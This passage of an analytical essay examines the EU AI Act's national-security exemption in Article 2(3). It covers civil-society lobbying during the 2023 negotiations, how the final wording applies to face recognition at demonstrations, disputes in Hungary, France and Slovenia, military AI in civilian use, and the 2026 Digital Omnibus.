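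The deadline helps explain why negotiators reached a deal in December. According to Maggiore and colleagues, the Spanish presidency wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections, in which it expected the far right to make gains, and before Hungary took over the presidency that July. But this pressure gave both the Council and Parliament a reason to compromise, so it does not explain why Parliament gave way on this point. It explains even less if officials added national security to the exclusion in January, after the December talks.

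The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. France's last two objections concerned copyright and the threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024).

### What the coalition gained elsewhere

AlgorithmWatch and its partners did better on other demands. The general approach had not required a fundamental rights impact assessment. In November the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for an agreement with Parliament, and proposed a "light" version. The final Act requires an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers for certain uses. Police and migration authorities lost the full exemption from registration that the general approach had given them. Police who search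 recorded footage with face recognition need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, but they may obtain it up to 48 hours afterwards.

It is uncertain how much of this the coalition caused. In its notes, the presidency attributed the demands to Parliament and did not mention civil society. But AlgorithmWatch had called for impact assessments since the early drafts, and Parliament included them in its June text, so some influence is likely.

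These successes suggest one reason for the failure on national security. Parliament had adopted detailed articles on impact assessments and the bans, so the presidency had to bargain over that wording. The governments could weaken the impact assessments and still let Parliament claim a result. On Article 2(3), Parliament had only the Commission's old sentence and had not proposed a case-by-case exception that could serve as the basis for a compromise.

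The campaign's timing did not help. Coalition members had written to the governments about the exemption in 2022, but their first joint text of 2023 came in July, a month after Parliament's vote. AlgorithmWatch and its partners sent their last letter to the governments on 29 November, the day the ambassadors met to revise the negotiating mandate. By then the ambassadors already had the split version of Article 2(3) before them.

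## The exemption as law and in practice, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In the current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(3) has three parts. The first leaves the member states' competences in national security unaffected. The second exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or ...". The third extends the exemption to systems that are not marketed or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes.

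### How to read the wording

The words "in so far" attach the exemption to a particular sale or use, so the same system can be covered by the Act on one occasion and exempt on another. "With or without modification" means that an intelligence service can buy an ordinary commercial product and use it unchanged. "Regardless of the type of entity" extends the exemption to private contractors, but it also means that security services are not exempt automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) confirm that only the purpose counts, so an intelligence service that helps the police to solve burglaries gets no exemption for that work.

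Recital 24 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI systems used for more than one purpose. A company that sells a system for both national security and police work has to comply with the Act. If the police use a system built only for the security services, even temporarily, they have to make sure it complies. But if an intelligence service takes a system sold for civilian or police work and uses it for national security, the Act does not cover that use.

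This greatly weakens the word "exclusively". The word extends the Act's product rules to makers of the shared tools that ECNL had warned about in 2022, but it does little to control how an intelligence service uses those tools.

AlgorithmWatch was among more than 20 organisations that urged the Commission in January 2025 to put human rights first in its guidelines, as Biometric Update's *EU ban on high-risk AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* reported. In the guidelines, which are not binding, the Commission repeated the Court of Justice's definition of national security, noted that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it, and confirmed that the Act covers the EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex. It also cited the Court's 2020 rulings, but did not discuss how an exemption for private contractors fits with them.

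### Live face recognition at a demonstration

Cameras can scan the crowd at a demonstration while software compares each face with a watch list as people walk past. How the Act treats this depends on who does it and why.

| | (a) Police investigating crime | (b) Intelligence service, solely for national security | (c) Both, on one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on live remote biometric identification | Applies, with three exceptions | Does not apply | Applies to the police's use only |
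| Prior approval, impact assessment, registration | Required | Not required | Required for the police's use only |
| The maker's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply | Do not apply if the maker supplies the system only for this purpose | Apply |

In case (a), the police may scan the crowd only if this is strictly necessary for one of three objectives: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety; or to find a suspect in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Identifying everyone who attended an unauthorised march fits none of these objectives.

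National law must also permit the practice. The police need a fundamental rights impact assessment, an entry in the EU database and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting.

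The intelligence service in case (b) needs none of this under the Act. The Commission's guidelines contain almost the same example and extend it to a private firm that an intelligence agency hires. The service must have a real national-security purpose. Under the Court's definition, the general risk of disorder at a march, even serious disorder, is a public-security matter, and dealing with it is police work under the Act. But nothing in Article 2(3) requires the service to show its purpose to anyone before it switches on the cameras.

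In case (c), the police have to follow the rules in (a) while the service, using the same cameras and software, does not. The law is less clear when the two uses overlap. If the service scans the crowd partly to help a prosecution, its purpose is no longer exclusively national security. If it scans for its own reasons and passes a match to the police the next day, neither Article 2(3) nor recital 24 settles whether the original scan was exempt.

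### AlgorithmWatch's verdicts on the final Act

Just after the deal of December 2023, Müller and Spielkamp published AlgorithmWatch's first assessment of it, *AI Act deal*. They welcomed the impact assessment and the transparency duties, and credited civil-society pressure for both. They also criticised exceptions for high-risk systems in national security, law enforcement and migration. This understated the national-security exemption, which removes the bans as well as the high-risk duties, but no final text existed yet. They warned that the technical drafting of the following weeks would be decisive. Their worry was justified on national security, because the exemption in the January 2024 text was broader than the one announced in December.

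Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. That day, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) wrote in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* that governments would be able to exempt themselves for any activity "they deem relevant" to national security. Their claim is more accurate as a prediction of how governments might behave than as a description of the law, because the Court has defined "national security" and can review how a government applies the term.

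The same day, AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations published an open letter asking the German government to ban biometric mass surveillance without exceptions. The Act allows stricter national rules, and the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition for surveillance in public spaces. A national ban would also avoid the dispute over EU competence, because the German parliament could bind German intelligence services even if the EU could not. AlgorithmWatch did not make this argument. It warned that gaps for national security would remain even if governments restricted biometric surveillance, as they would if a ban covered only the police.

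In their April 2024 analysis, AlgorithmWatch and its partners also criticised the national-security exemption in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that countries outside the EU can join. ECNL and Stop Killer Robots had already criticised the exemption in 2023.

The two exemptions differ slightly, however. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) points out that the convention's December 2023 draft exempted only the protection of "essential" national-security interests. Its drafters also wanted any exemption to be consistent with international law, including human rights. Vogiatzoglou noted on Verfassungsblog that the convention still includes a reminder of governments' obligations under that law. Article 2(3) contains no such reminder, although the same human-rights treaties bind every EU government.

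### What still binds the security services

Besides the possible conflict with the Court's case law, Vogiatzoglou sees constraints that may limit the effect of Article 2(3) even if nobody challenges it. One is data-protection law, which still covers an intelligence service that runs face recognition on footage from a shopping centre's cameras, though a service can avoid this by filming the crowd itself.

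Another constraint is commercial, because security services may lack the money and skills to develop AI without industry. Vogiatzoglou argues that a supplier selling to both security services and other customers would have to build two versions of its product, one compliant with the Act and one not, and doubts that the second would be profitable. But the supplier would not need a second version, because recital 24 lets an intelligence service use the compliant one without the Act applying to that use. The services may therefore get better-tested tools, but the market will not make them seek a judge's approval before using them.

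The line between national and public security is blurred. The more closely intelligence services and police cooperate, the harder it becomes to show that a system serves national security alone. But Vogiatzoglou also warns that some governments may stretch the national-security label to cover public security or border control.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would make little difference in practice. Ekker argued that an exception in the Act does not make a use lawful, because national laws and constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less hopeful, saying that oversight mostly begins "after the violation has taken place" and that the people affected often cannot complain or do not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.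 Van Brakel's point applies especially to secret surveillance, because people rarely learn that it has happened.

Dutch law gives Ekker some support. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 statute that requires the Dutch intelligence service to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. These duties resemble some of the Act's own and apply before any harm occurs. But Constantino and van der Linden do not think every member state offers the same protection, and they mention countries whose intelligence services have faced challenges over questionable practices.

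In Spain, the organisation Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused, citing national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected this reason and ordered access in 2025, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026). The dispute was about access to information, not the AI Act, but it helps both sides of the argument. It shows that a national court can examine and reject a national-security claim, and that this can take seven years.

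### Hungary, France and Slovenia

The best-known dispute over police face recognition since the bans took effect concerns Hungary's Pride marches, but the Hungarian government did not rely on the exemption. Prabu and Wisniak, who both work for ECNL, wrote in February 2026 that Hungary had not invoked national security, and there is no known case of it doing so since. Hungary banned Pride events in 2025 and, according to Prabu and Wisniak, used face recognition against protesters, possibly in direct breach of Article 5. ECNL and two other civil-liberties groups urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings.

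They added that a government could easily justify such surveillance under the pretence of national security. That argument would be weak, because police who identify people at a banned march are enforcing the law, and the Commission's guidelines put all law-enforcement use under the Act. Hungary is therefore more a test of whether the EU enforces its existing rules than of what the exemption permits.

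The dispute later became somewhat less urgent for other reasons. The Court of Justice found that the "child protection" law behind the Pride ban breached EU law. On 4 June 2026 prosecutors dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor for organising the 2025 march (HVG, *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergely ellen a Pride megszervezése miatt*, 2026). A new government had taken office in May, and on 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the "child protection" law (Lavers, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*, 2026). It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the rules on face recognition.

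A more likely use of the exemption comes from France, where intelligence services have been allowed since 2015 to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to find possible terrorists. In 2024 a new law authorised an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, which the parliamentary intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat". That description could create a legal problem, because in a later telecoms case the Court required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" before a state could order general data retention for national security. Prabu and Wisniak consider it an open question whether these rulings apply to AI.

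In Slovenia, campaigners have turned to national law. Danes je nov dan, writing in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), accepted that the treaties make national security a national matter but denied that they require a complete exclusion from EU law. It asked the Slovenian government for a strict protocol separating national-security uses of AI from criminal investigation. It also asked for a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those for national security, and a way to suspend any system that violates fundamental rights.

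The protocol is the more promising idea because, unlike Article 2(3), it would give officials a test to apply before they use a system. The register raises the same secrecy problem as the coalition's 2023 demand that intelligence services make public entries.

### Military systems in civilian use

The military part of the exemption raises a related problem when a system moves into civilian use. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two projects with money from the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the defence company Hensoldt, develops AI for military settings with little data. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on military cybersecurity, and separately offers an AI product for both defence and civil infrastructure. Besliu does not report that anything from either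 project has reached civilian use.

Under recital 24, even brief civilian use would bring a military AI system under the Act. Constantino and van der Linden give use in prisons and during riots as examples, and expect such a system would usually count as high-risk. They doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance.

Their doubt is reasonable, because a police force that adopts an army's software would have to account for training data it never saw. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argued that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that procurement and certification standards already govern defence systems in practice. These standards may make a system reliable, but they do not necessarily cover the risks to civilians' rights that the Act addresses.

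### The 2026 Omnibus and the courts

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, changes paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, but leaves paragraph 3 unchanged.

The Omnibus nevertheless changed the exemption's practical effect for now by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems such as face recognition from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The coalition noted in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that public authorities have until August 2030 for some systems. Until these dates, the police are also free of most high-risk duties, so the intelligence services differ mainly in being exempt from the bans.

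AlgorithmWatch contributed to that joint analysis in June 2026 and published a shorter version, *The AI Omnibus*. The coalition opposed the whole package and listed gaps that legislators had ignored, such as emotion recognition by police and migration authorities and the export of banned systems. It did not mention the national-security exemption. Its objection to reopening the Act at all may explain why it did not ask for a change to Article 2(3), but it did raise the other gaps.

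This probably reflects a change of priorities, not of opinion. In August 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* (2025) had repeated that governments invoking the exception "can even use prohibited AI applications" without the Act's safeguards. That is correct for an intelligence service acting solely for national security, as in case (b), but invoking the exception would not be enough if the real purpose were police work.

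The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) by December 2026. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control, predicts substantial litigation over the Act and lists the scope of the national-security exemption among the Act's conflicts with existing law. Prabu and Wisniak advise campaigners to bring such cases and want courts to apply the conditions from the telecoms rulings to AI. A court that agreed would impose something close to the case-by-case exception that AlgorithmWatch and its partners failed to get from the legislators.
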